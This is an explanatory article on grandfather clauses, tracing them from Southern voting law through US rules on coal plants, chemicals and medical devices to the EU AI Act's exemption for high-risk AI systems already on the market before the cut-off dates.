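# Exemptions for existing AI systems in new safety laws, and how far voluntary compliance fills the gap

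## What a grandfather clause is and the choices open to lawmakers

A grandfather clause exempts what already existed before a set date from a new rule. New safety laws often contain one, and a recent example is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's requirements for AI in hiring take effect on 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. If two companies build identical tools that filter job applications for private employers, and one goes on sale in the EU on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December, only the first is on sale before the requirements take effect.

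Before the second company may sell its tool, it must show that the tool meets requirements on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters, and enter the tool in a public database. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a guide to the Act, also lists duties that continue after the sale, such as reporting serious incidents. The first company has none of these duties. It may keep selling copies to new customers in 2028 and later, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If the second tool helps an employer reject an applicant in 2031, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision, but the Act gives no such right to an applicant rejected with the first tool's help.

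The cut-off date separates the two tools. An existing system is an AI system that was on the market or in use before that date.

### Origin in voting law

The term "grandfather clause" comes from the American South. After Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention that followed the Civil War, white-dominated legislatures in several Southern states set literacy tests, poll taxes and property requirements to keep Black citizens from voting. The same rules would have shut out many poor white men, so some states exempted anyone who could vote before the war, or by some early date, along with that person's descendants. This let a white man who could not read qualify through his grandfather, but it did not help the grandson of a slave.

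Oklahoma's version reached the US Supreme Court in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). An amendment to the state constitution required voters to be able to read and write any section of that constitution. It exempted anyone who, on or before 1 January 1866, had a right to vote under any form of government or lived in a foreign country, along with their direct descendants. Two election officers turned Black voters away under this rule in 1910, and a federal jury convicted the officers of conspiracy. Their lawyers argued that it was a sufficient defence that the clause never mentioned race, since anyone of any colour who met the standard could vote.

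Chief Justice Edward White could find no reason for choosing the 1866 date except that it fell before the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote on account of race. He wrote that there was no "peculiar necromancy" in 1866 that could make people fitter to vote, and the Court held the clause void.

The term survived and lost its racial content, though some lawyers now prefer "legacy clause". Product and environmental law adopted the mechanism, in which a date decides who must meet a standard, whatever the merits of the person or thing on either side of it. White's question about the reason for the date still applies. *Recital 177*, on the European Commission's site, gives the official answer for the EU AI Act: legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and no disruption to systems already in use.

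### Four ways to treat what already exists

Nearly every change in the law raises this problem, because people have already built, bought or invested under the old rules. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If a tax changes after the first year and applies only from then on, lawyers will call the change prospective, even though it affects twenty-nine thirtieths of the return. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, sorted American environmental statutes by how much relief they gave to incumbents. Most product laws take one of four positions.

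| Treatment | What the rule demands of existing things | A law that does this |
|---|---|---|
| Apply at once | Compliance from the first day | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (US), liability for spills |
| Apply after a grace period | Compliance by a fixed later date | US rules on underground storage tanks |
| Exempt until changed | Nothing, unless the owner modifies the thing enough | Clean Air Act (US), coal-fired power plants |
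| Exempt for good | Nothing | US motor vehicle safety standards |

The Oil Pollution Act raised the limits on shipowners' liability for spills, and the new limits covered every incident after 18 August 1990, whatever the age of the ship. The same statute required double hulls but gave existing vessels a phase-out schedule. The cost of complying largely explains why the law used a different option for each rule, since higher liability for future spills did not require shipowners to rebuild anything. Huber found more widely that rules on liability, taxes and disclosure seldom spare incumbents, while rules that require new technology usually do. Applying a rule immediately is still milder than applying it retroactively, as Congress did in the 1980 Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up waste that many of them had dumped legally.

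A grace period is a fixed time after which existing things must comply too. Owners of underground tanks already in use had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and then faced fines of up to $11,000 a day. Lawmakers can also ease a transition with money, as Congress did by setting up a trust fund for owners who could not afford the work. A deadline leaves little room for dispute, but somebody has to enforce it. In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that more than a quarter of the tanks still did not comply. Missed deadlines make later ones less credible, and an industry that expects a rigid deadline has a reason to lobby for a late one.

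Under the Clean Air Act, old power plants were exempt from the strict limits on new ones until their owners modified them. This type of exemption is called permanent because it has no end date, and the owner loses it only by changing the exempted thing enough. The owner therefore has considerable control over when the exemption ends and a motive to keep it indefinitely. Lawyers can also dispute what counts as a change. Some legislators have chosen triggers that leave less room for dispute. Berkeley, California, requires energy and water improvements in a home when the owner sells it or spends $50,000 or more on renovations. The trigger can also be a regulator's decision, which may be slow. Old hazardous waste sites in the US kept their looser terms until the Environmental Protection Agency ruled on their permits, which took years because there were thousands of applications to process.

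The exemption in the last row of the table is the most generous, but in practice it is often the least troubling. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment*, a safety standard applies only to vehicles manufactured on or after the day it takes effect, so older cars are exempt for life. But cars wear out, and because the exemption covers individual cars, a manufacturer that keeps the same model in production must bring every new one up to the standard. The EU's exemption for AI covers the type and model instead. Software doesn't wear out, and if one copy is lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, later copies are exempt too, so the number of exempt copies can grow after that date.

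### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. It grades AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. High-risk AI systems face the strictest requirements short of a ban. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring, marking students' work and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for chatbots and generators of synthetic images, audio or text are lighter, and mainly require that people be told they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face no new requirements.

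Duties under the EU AI Act depend on a few definitions in *Article 3*. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If a software firm makes a CV-screening tool and a bank uses it to screen applicants, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

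A system is "placed on the market" when its provider first supplies it, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Training a system or launching it outside the EU does not count. A company that builds a tool only for its own use never places it on the market, so the Act also covers first use, which it calls "putting into service". The date of either event determines whether a high-risk system falls before or after the cut-off.

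The Act also separates AI systems from general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is the working product, such as a chatbot or the hiring tool, including any model inside it. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises the models and some of the systems built on them.

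A hiring tool may well run on a language model that a different company trained. Each company then has its own duties and cut-off date, and a new tool can contain a model that counts as old.

Three of the four treatments in the table appear in the EU AI Act. Under *Article 111*, the bans apply to both old and new systems, older general-purpose models have a grace period until August 2027, and high-risk systems in private use are exempt until their design changes significantly. The recitals of the EU's AI Omnibus, which are the explanatory passages before the articles, also use "grace period" for the last arrangement, which can mislead because that exemption has no fixed end date.

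### Exemption, delay and non-enforcement

The law may exempt an existing system from a requirement. A developer may also avoid a penalty for two different reasons, which reports on the Act often confuse.

One option is to delay the rules for everyone. The high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no hiring tool has to meet those requirements, regardless of when it went on sale. The delay also enlarges the exemption for existing systems, because the cut-off date moved with the start date. Hiring tools that enter the market during the additional sixteen months will count as existing systems when the rules take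 effect.

The other is a duty that applies but that no regulator can yet enforce. Providers who released general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, but the Commission received its enforcement powers only a year later. During that year the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models. A provider that ignored its duties in March 2026 was breaking the law but ran no immediate risk of a fine. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn. A similar gap can arise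 without any date in a statute. Huber notes that authorities can spare incumbents under a neutral law by choosing whom to pursue.

These distinctions affect whether a developer's conduct counts as voluntary. A company that tested its hiring tool in 2026 against requirements not yet in force did more than the Act required, so it acted voluntarily in the strict sense. A company that published a training data summary for a new model in early 2026 did not, because the Act already required the summary, even though there was no threat of a penalty. Both cases are evidence of what developers do when nobody can force them to act.

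### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no law requires and no regulator can enforce as such. The EU has solicited such promises. *Recital 178* of the AI Act encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying during the transitional period. The European Commission's AI Pact collects pledges from companies to carry out parts of the Act early. More than 230 companies have signed, and the Commission describes the pledges as "declarations of engagement".

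Some arrangements fit the definition only in part. Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign use it to show that they meet duties they would have anyway. A company under investigation by the AI Office can also voluntarily offer commitments, which the Office then makes binding by formal decision, and breaching them can lead to a fine.

A voluntary promise matters much more when a system is exempt. The bans still apply to it, as do other laws such as those on discrimination and data protection. But it is largely up to the developer whether anyone tests the 1 December hiring tool for bias to the Act's standard, keeps the records the Act would require, or trains a person to overrule it. A company that pledges to comply early with a coming rule is doing work it will have to do anyway, whereas the provider of an exempt system has no deadline and can keep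 selling it for years without ever doing that work.

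## What exemptions did in power generation, chemicals and medical devices

In the 1970s, the US Congress wrote new safety laws for power plants, chemicals and medical devices. Each law set weaker requirements for existing plants and products than for new ones. Economists and lawyers have argued about such exemptions ever since, mostly about those for old coal plants.

### Why lawmakers exempt existing products

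Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1977 but exempted existing plants from the stricter rules, and Hsu (2006) summarises its reasons. Owners had invested under the old rules, and a sudden change would upset their expectations and discourage others from investing. Pollution controls are also cheaper to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. A scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust, costs between $269 million and $329 million for a typical 700-megawatt unit, according to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate in *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

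*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) made the cost argument precise. Suppose a factory installed a scrubber five years ago, and a newer type removes more pollution and costs less. A factory under construction should install the newer type. The old factory would have to pay full price for it and remove its existing scrubber, while the public would gain only the difference in pollution between the two. If that difference is worth less than the switch costs, requiring the switch wastes money.

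In Shavell's model, h is the harm an accident would cause, p(x) is the probability of an accident when a company has spent x on precautions, and x* is what a newcomer ought to spend today. The existing company should keep its old precautions when

p(x)h < x* + p(x*)h

The left side is the expected harm if nothing changes. The right side is the price of the new precautions plus the expected harm that remains. Suppose a refinery's old safety device leaves a 5% chance of a $1 million accident, an expected loss of $50,000. A newer device costs $40,000 and cuts the chance to 2%, an expected loss of $20,000. Switching would bring the total to $60,000, so the refinery should keep the old device. A refinery with no device and a 10% chance of the same accident faces an expected loss of $100,000, so it should buy the newer device.

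The argument covers only precautions that last. Inspecting a tank for leaks three times a week costs an old company as much as a new one, so Shavell sees no reason to exempt anyone from a rule on inspections. The argument also applies only where the law sets a standard, because companies that must pay for all the harm they cause will weigh the cost of switching themselves. Shavell extends the argument to companies that invested before there was any rule, but those companies may have taken few precautions, in which case the public gains more from making them comply.

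Lawmakers also exempt existing plants for political reasons. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) notes that existing companies can lobby, while the companies that will build the next generation of plants often don't exist yet. In the 1960s, for example, California's car owners defeated a requirement to fit emission controls to cars already on the road. Existing companies may even welcome strict standards for new plants, because these keep competitors out. Environmental groups often support such standards as a sign of progress, and exempting existing plants helps legislators avoid closures in their own districts. *Legal Experts Debate "Grandfathering" in Clean Air Act* (Harvey, 2016) reports an event at which Richard Revesz, a law professor and longtime critic of the exemption for coal plants, called it "a way to buy the support of existing sources".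 A law that depends on that support may not pass without an exemption.

### The case against

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that a change in the law is a business risk much like any other. Governments don't usually compensate a company when demand for its product collapses, and Kaplow saw little reason to treat losses from new laws differently. The 2003 article illustrates the point with floods. If a government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects an exemption if its product turns out to be dangerous will produce too much of it.

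Kaplow also finds the appeal to reliance circular. Whether companies can reasonably expect relief depends on whether governments usually give it, so expectations cannot settle which policy is right. When a product is harmful, an exemption is worse than cash compensation, because a compensated manufacturer stops making the product while an exempt one continues. An exempt manufacturer can also be better off than before the rule, since the rule keeps out new rivals. If lawmakers announce an exemption in advance, companies may hurry to qualify. The EU AI Act creates the same incentive before its cut-off date.

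All of this assumes that the new law is good. An exemption from a bad law limits the damage, and Kaplow accepts that the prospect of relief can change which laws governments pass. In 2003 he said that some people had read his 1986 article as a blanket rule because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

Shavell replies that Kaplow's argument fits taxes and strict liability but not safety standards. A company that must install a particular scrubber has no choice that could be distorted, though Shavell concedes in a footnote that regulated companies still make some decisions that affect risk. He also argues that a well-informed regulator would exempt only those companies for which switching isn't worth the cost. That asks a lot of a regulator, and statutes usually exempt everything older than a given date, whether or not it would be cheap to improve.

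The two also agreed for a time that exemptions should not serve as insurance, because companies could buy insurance privately. Shavell (2024) has since argued instead, in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, that losses from a new law are hard to insure because the law affects many companies at once. He concludes that lawmakers should generally set new standards somewhat below the level that would otherwise be best. This argument supports a milder rule, but not necessarily a full exemption for old products.

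Defenders and critics of exemptions largely agree about coal plants. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, acknowledge the high cost of retrofitting but argue that an exemption without significant limits creates bad incentives and is unfair. Shavell also objects to the unlimited duration of the coal plants' exemption. Old equipment costs more to maintain each year, and pollution controls keep improving, so an exemption that made sense at the start may not later.

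### How an exemption keeps old products in use

Exempting old products from a rule also affects owners' decisions about replacing them. Suppose an old system costs its owner 100 a year to keep, a new one would cost 90, and a safety rule adds 25 to the cost of a new one. Suppose also that, on a separate scale, the old system causes harm of 10 a year, a new system without safeguards causes 6, and a new system that complies causes 2.

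| Rule | Yearly cost of keeping | Yearly cost of replacing | Owner's choice | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 90 | Replace | 6 |
| New systems must comply, old one exempt | 100 | 115 | Keep | 10 |
| Old one must comply too, at 40 a year | 140 | 115 | Replace | 2 |

The rule with the exemption produces more harm than no rule because only owners who replace their systems pay the 25. Requiring a retrofit gives the best result for safety, even though nobody retrofits, because buying a compliant new system is cheaper than keeping the old one and paying 140 to retrofit it.

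Old systems wear out, so the damage from the exemption is temporary. If the cost of keeping the old system rises by 4 a year, it passes 115 in the fifth year and the owner replaces the system. By then the exemption has caused 16 more units of harm than having no rule would have. The compliant system then prevents 4 units of harm a year, which offsets the extra harm by the end of the eighth year.

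Whether to end the exemption still depends on the figures. A lawmaker who applies the rule to new systems accepts a cost of 25 to avoid 4 units of harm. Ending the exemption is far better value, since it costs the owner 15 and avoids 8 units. But if the old system already met an earlier standard and caused only 3 units of harm, ending the exemption would cost 15 to avoid a single unit, and Shavell's argument for leaving the system alone would apply.

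The idea comes from the economist Howard Gruenspecht, who published a study of car emissions in 1982. Strict standards for new cars raised their price, so some drivers kept their older, dirtier cars for longer. Gruenspecht estimated how strongly buyers respond to prices to calculate the effect of the 1981 standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Stavins reports that, in these calculations, sales of new cars were 2% to 5% lower over the first five years. Compared with having no new standards, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5% lower than without the standards and hydrocarbons 15% lower. These were model calculations, and much of the period was still in the future when Gruenspecht published them. He also found that adding a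 $250 payment for scrapping a fifteen-year-old car would do better than the standards alone.

Stavins reviews later studies that tested the idea on factories and power plants. Maloney and Brady (1988) found that utilities invested less in new plants where air regulation was stricter, and concluded that the delay had harmed the environment. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found that regulation had raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests that the older plants may not have been much dirtier, because fuel efficiency in new coal plants had stopped improving in the 1970s. Becker and Henderson (2000) found that exemptions helped old plants making organic chemicals to survive, including some that would otherwise have been unprofitable.

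The exemption also affected how much companies used their plants. Scrubbers are expensive to run, and Stanton (1993) found that when demand was low, utilities cut output at their new, scrubbed units and kept the old ones going. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) used differences between states' sulphur dioxide rules to isolate the effect of the federal exemption, and found that it made old boilers less likely to be retired. The evidence that exemptions delay replacement is fairly consistent. There is less evidence that they raise total pollution above what it would be with no rule, and in Gruenspecht's own figures that effect is temporary.

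### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

Since 1977 a programme called New Source Review has required the owner of a new power plant to get a permit and install modern pollution controls. The owner of an older plant needs a permit only before making a "major modification", a change that would significantly increase its emissions. Congress expected that owners of older plants would eventually either install controls or shut the plants down.

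Power companies had expected a coal plant to have a useful life of about thirty years. By 2012, more than three-quarters of US coal capacity was older than that, and nearly a fifth had been running for over fifty years, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016). Using data for 2010, the US Government Accountability Office compared fossil-fuel units that started up in or before 1978 with later ones. The 1,485 older units produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75% of the sulphur dioxide, 64% of the nitrogen oxides and 54% of the carbon dioxide. They emitted 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as the newer units for the same amount of electricity.

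Part of that gap comes from differences in fuel rather than from the exemption. Coal supplied 93% of the older group's electricity, while many newer units burn natural gas, and a coal unit emits over ninety times as much sulphur dioxide as a gas unit for the same output. In a fairer comparison, of coal units alone, only 26% of the older ones had sulphur dioxide controls, against 63% of the newer ones. But fuel and the exemption are not entirely separate, since an owner who keeps an old coal plant running has less reason to build a gas plant.

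Under the rule on modifications, owners decide for themselves whether a project needs a permit, and in many cases no regulator checks the decision. Routine maintenance doesn't count as a modification, so owners have an incentive to describe large projects as routine. The EPA made enforcement at coal plants a national priority only in 1999. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2012) reports that the EPA had investigated 831 units and alleged violations at 467. Some courts disagreed with the EPA about what needed a permit, so the 467 allegations can't all be treated as proven. Settlements covering 263 units committed their owners to about $12.8 billion of new pollution controls.

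Shavell criticises the test itself because an owner could rebuild much of a plant and stay exempt as long as its emissions didn't rise, even though a major overhaul is often the cheapest time to install modern controls. His model also predicts that a threshold will lead a cluster of companies to invest exactly as much as they can without losing the exemption, which for some is less than would be sensible. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* reports some evidence of this caution at old coal plants, where the risk of enforcement appeared to reduce capital spending but had no discernible effect on operating costs.

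Regulators tried to solve this by loosening the threshold. In October 2003 the EPA issued a final rule that let owners replace equipment worth up to 20% of a unit's replacement cost without a permit, but a court later struck it down. Nash and Revesz accept that the looser policy would have allowed some useful upgrades, but argue that it would also have discouraged others, because an owner who can renew an exempt plant piece by piece has less reason to replace it.

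Congress regulated the old plants another way in 1990, when it capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let owners trade allowances. Owners must use an allowance for every tonne they emit, whatever the age of the plant, and Stavins recommends replacing exemptions with this kind of even-handed rule. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, questions whether imposing national standards on old plants from the start would have worked.

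### Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, so that the agency could review it. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce went onto an inventory without this review. Any company could make them in any quantity, even if it had never made them before.

The EPA could still restrict an existing chemical, but it had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court threw most of the ban out two years later in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the agency had not properly considered milder options. The GAO reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted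 only five existing chemicals under the Act.

Part of the problem was that the agency needed evidence of risk before it could order a company to test a chemical, and without tests it often had no evidence. Here the exemption probably did more harm by leaving old chemicals unexamined than by keeping safer ones off the market, because the requirements for new chemicals were light. The GAO noted that only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety data.

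Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA must now prioritize existing chemicals and evaluate the high-priority ones, normally within three years. It judges risk without regard to cost, can order tests more easily, and no longer has to find the least burdensome remedy. The reform also required companies to report which chemicals were still in use, and their reports covered fewer than half of the roughly 86,000 then on the inventory.

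So existing chemicals are no longer exempt in principle, but in practice each stays exempt until the EPA evaluates it. The law required the agency to have at least twenty evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. At twenty every three years, evaluating a thousand chemicals would take 150 years. By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated. One was chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the US, which the EPA restricted 33 years after the court overturned the earlier ban.

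### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

When Congress began to regulate medical devices in 1976, it let existing devices stay on the market. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can also sell a new device if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety. Once cleared, the new device can itself serve as a predicate.

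This avoids the problem in the replacement example, because a new product that resembles an old one doesn't carry heavy extra costs. But the old product then sets the standard for the new one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, against 1,200 hours on the full approval process for high-risk devices, and that the shorter review dealt with equivalence rather than safety. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended replacing the route altogether. It reasoned that similarity to an older device is little evidence of safety if nobody tested the older device.

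DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled a metal hip implant in 2010. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's chain of predicates back more than five decades. Some of those predicates had already left the market. Each step in the chain involved a modest difference, but none required a clinical trial of the design that eventually reached patients.

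Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) looked at 113 device recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 71% of them and devices with full approval for 19%. The recalls show that the FDA cleared many devices capable of serious harm through 510(k). The larger share doesn't mean that a 510(k) device is more likely to fail, though, because far more devices use that route.

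Most AI medical devices in the US have reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which clears a device based on its similarity to an earlier one. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traces the predecessors of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had devices without AI in their first generation of predecessors. The AI's task also often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology, so a device could be cleared based on an earlier one whose software did a different job. The researchers considered this a safety concern, but they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

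*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by late 2024 had been recalled at least once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were overrepresented among those recalled. That fits the worry that comparing a device with an older product can miss faults that a trial would find. It doesn't isolate the effect of relying on an older product, since a device can lack clinical evidence for other reasons.

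### How far the comparison with AI holds

The exemption for existing chemicals is the closest of the three to the EU's treatment of high-risk AI systems, because neither exempt chemicals nor exempt software have a fixed limit on how much can be supplied. An AI provider can meet new demand by copying the old design at almost no cost. An exempt coal plant's boilers limited how much electricity and pollution it could produce, so a power company that needed more capacity had to build a plant under the new rules.

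The comparison with AI is weakest on product lifespan. Stavins expects exemptions to do the most damage where equipment lasts longest, as with power plants and buildings. Developers often replace AI software within a year or two, and general-purpose models in particular have short commercial lives. Fast progress can also outweigh the advantage of an exemption. In the replacement example, if the cost of a new system falls from 90 to 70, compliance brings the total to 95, so the owner replaces the old system, which costs 100, without any legal pressure.

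But software doesn't always go out of use when something better appears. The GAO reported in 2019 that the ten federal computer systems most in need of modernisation were between about 8 and 51 years old. A tool for scoring benefit claims or loan applications can become part of an organisation's records, staff training and procedures, and replacing it then costs much more than a new licence. The coal record is a better guide to systems like these than to chatbots. Fast progress also makes any delay in replacing old systems more harmful if the newer ones are safer, which is easier to assume for boilers than for AI.

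The cost argument for exemptions is weaker for software than for power plants. Each old coal plant needs its own scrubber, while a provider can correct a design once and send the correction to every customer. Some EU requirements, such as monitoring a system after sale, involve continuing effort of the kind that Shavell would not exempt anyone from. Others are harder to meet late. A provider that never recorded where its training data came from may have to collect new data and retrain the system. Kaplow's point about incentives is also stronger here than in Shavell's scrubber example. No EU standard governs how to build a hiring tool until the high-risk rules apply, but the requirements have been public since 2024, so a developer can choose whether to prepare for them.

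The question of what counts as a change comes up far more often for software than it did for coal plants, because a utility might consider a major overhaul once a decade, while a software provider may release a new version every month. Like the utility, the provider has reason to avoid any improvement that might end the exemption, even one that would make the product safer. The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the 510(k) route, so a provider cannot claim an old product's status for a new one. But it can make many small updates, none significant alone, that together could leave an exempt system almost as different from its original design as the hip implant was from its predecessors.

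## The EU AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market

Article 111 of the EU AI Act contains the exemption that gives AI providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, replaced the article's main paragraph. The Act now applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the cut-off date only if those systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. "Operators" include providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. A company that starts using an exempt system years after the cut-off date is therefore free of the Act's high-risk duties, just like the company that built it.

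The exemption does not extend to the Act's bans, which apply to every system, old or new. Existing systems intended for public authorities are exempt only temporarily and must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. Article 111(1) sets a later deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large border and police databases. These include the Schengen Information System, where police and border guards look up wanted people and stolen documents, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints.

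### The dates

| Kind of system | Cut-off date | What an existing system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, until its design changes significantly |
| AI in products that EU safety laws cover (Annex I), such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, until its design changes significantly |
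| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the use | Comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| Components of the EU's large border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

In the first three rows, the cut-off date is also the date from which new systems must comply. AI in machinery is a special case because the Omnibus moved most of the requirements for it into separate machinery rules, which the Commission still has to write, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

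Some published accounts give the wrong deadline for public authorities. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* both give 31 December 2030, which applies only to the databases. The regulation gives public authorities until 2 August 2030, the date also given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A city council that relied on the Commission's answer would plan to comply five months late. The same answer still describes existing systems as those on the market before 2 August 2026, the cut-off before the Omnibus.

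The Omnibus did not change the paragraph on databases, whose cut-off date falls four months before the rules for AI in border control begin. A component that goes into service in October 2027 misses that cut-off and seems to fall under the general paragraph, which would require it to comply by August 2030, earlier than older components of the same database. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this. In the meantime, the Act does have some effect on the older components. Under the text of Article 111(1) in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, officials must take the Act's requirements into account whenever they evaluate one of the databases, and lawmakers must do so when they replace or amend the law governing it.

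### How the delay moved the cut-off date

The original Article 111(2) exempted systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. When lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, they replaced that date with "the date of application of Chapter III", the part of the Act on high-risk systems, so the cut-off moved with the start of the rules. If they had kept the original date, a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from December 2027.

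The change matters even more for AI in regulated products. Under the original Act, the cut-off date was August 2026, but the rules for these products were due to apply a year later, in August 2027. A medical device with AI that came onto the market between those dates would have had to comply once the rules applied. The Omnibus postponed the rules by one year, to August 2028, and made that the cut-off date too, so these products have two more years to qualify for the exemption.

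The new wording comes from the European Commission's 2025 proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission wanted the start of the rules to depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready. The rules would begin six months after it confirmed this for Annex III uses and twelve months after for regulated products, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Nobody could have known the start date in advance, so a fixed cut-off date in Article 111 might not have matched it. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council and Parliament both rejected the conditional start and chose fixed dates. They kept the reference to Chapter III, although they could by then have written a fixed cut-off date.

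That reference is ambiguous because the sections of Chapter III don't all start to apply on the same date. Section 4, on the bodies that certify AI systems, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Section 5, on standards, certificates and registration, has no start date of its own, so it follows the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. Sections 1 to 3, which define high-risk systems and contain the main requirements, start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028.

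SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a German law firm's guide to the changes, takes the cut-off to be the date when Sections 1 to 3 start to apply to the kind of system in question. Cuatrecasas reads it the same way. This is the most natural reading, because Recital 39 of the Omnibus describes existing systems as those on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, and a provider of a hiring tool doesn't need time to prepare for the rules on certification bodies. The 2025 date would also shrink an exemption that the same recital presents as a way to give providers enough time.

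Shortly before the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal, another law firm, Slaughter and May, reached the opposite conclusion in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. It wrote that the exemption would not protect systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027, because the Omnibus negotiations had not dealt with it. The firm relied on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which still gave the old cut-off date. But in November 2025 the Commission had proposed removing that date, and the adopted article no longer contains it.

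The narrower reading still has some support in Recital 177 of the original Act, which ties the exemption to the Act's "general date of application", still 2 August 2026. This argument looks weak, because a recital can't override the article it explains and the newer recital supports the other reading. But only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter, and until it does, a provider that launches a tool in 2027 and relies on the exemption takes a small legal risk.

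### One sale exempts all later copies

Under Recital 39, the exemption applies to the "type and model" of a system. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit in the EU before the cut-off date, or a user put one into service there by then, the provider can keep supplying others without extra duties or certificates as long as the design stays unchanged. The US exemption for older cars, by contrast, covers only individual cars, so it applies to fewer of them as owners replace them.

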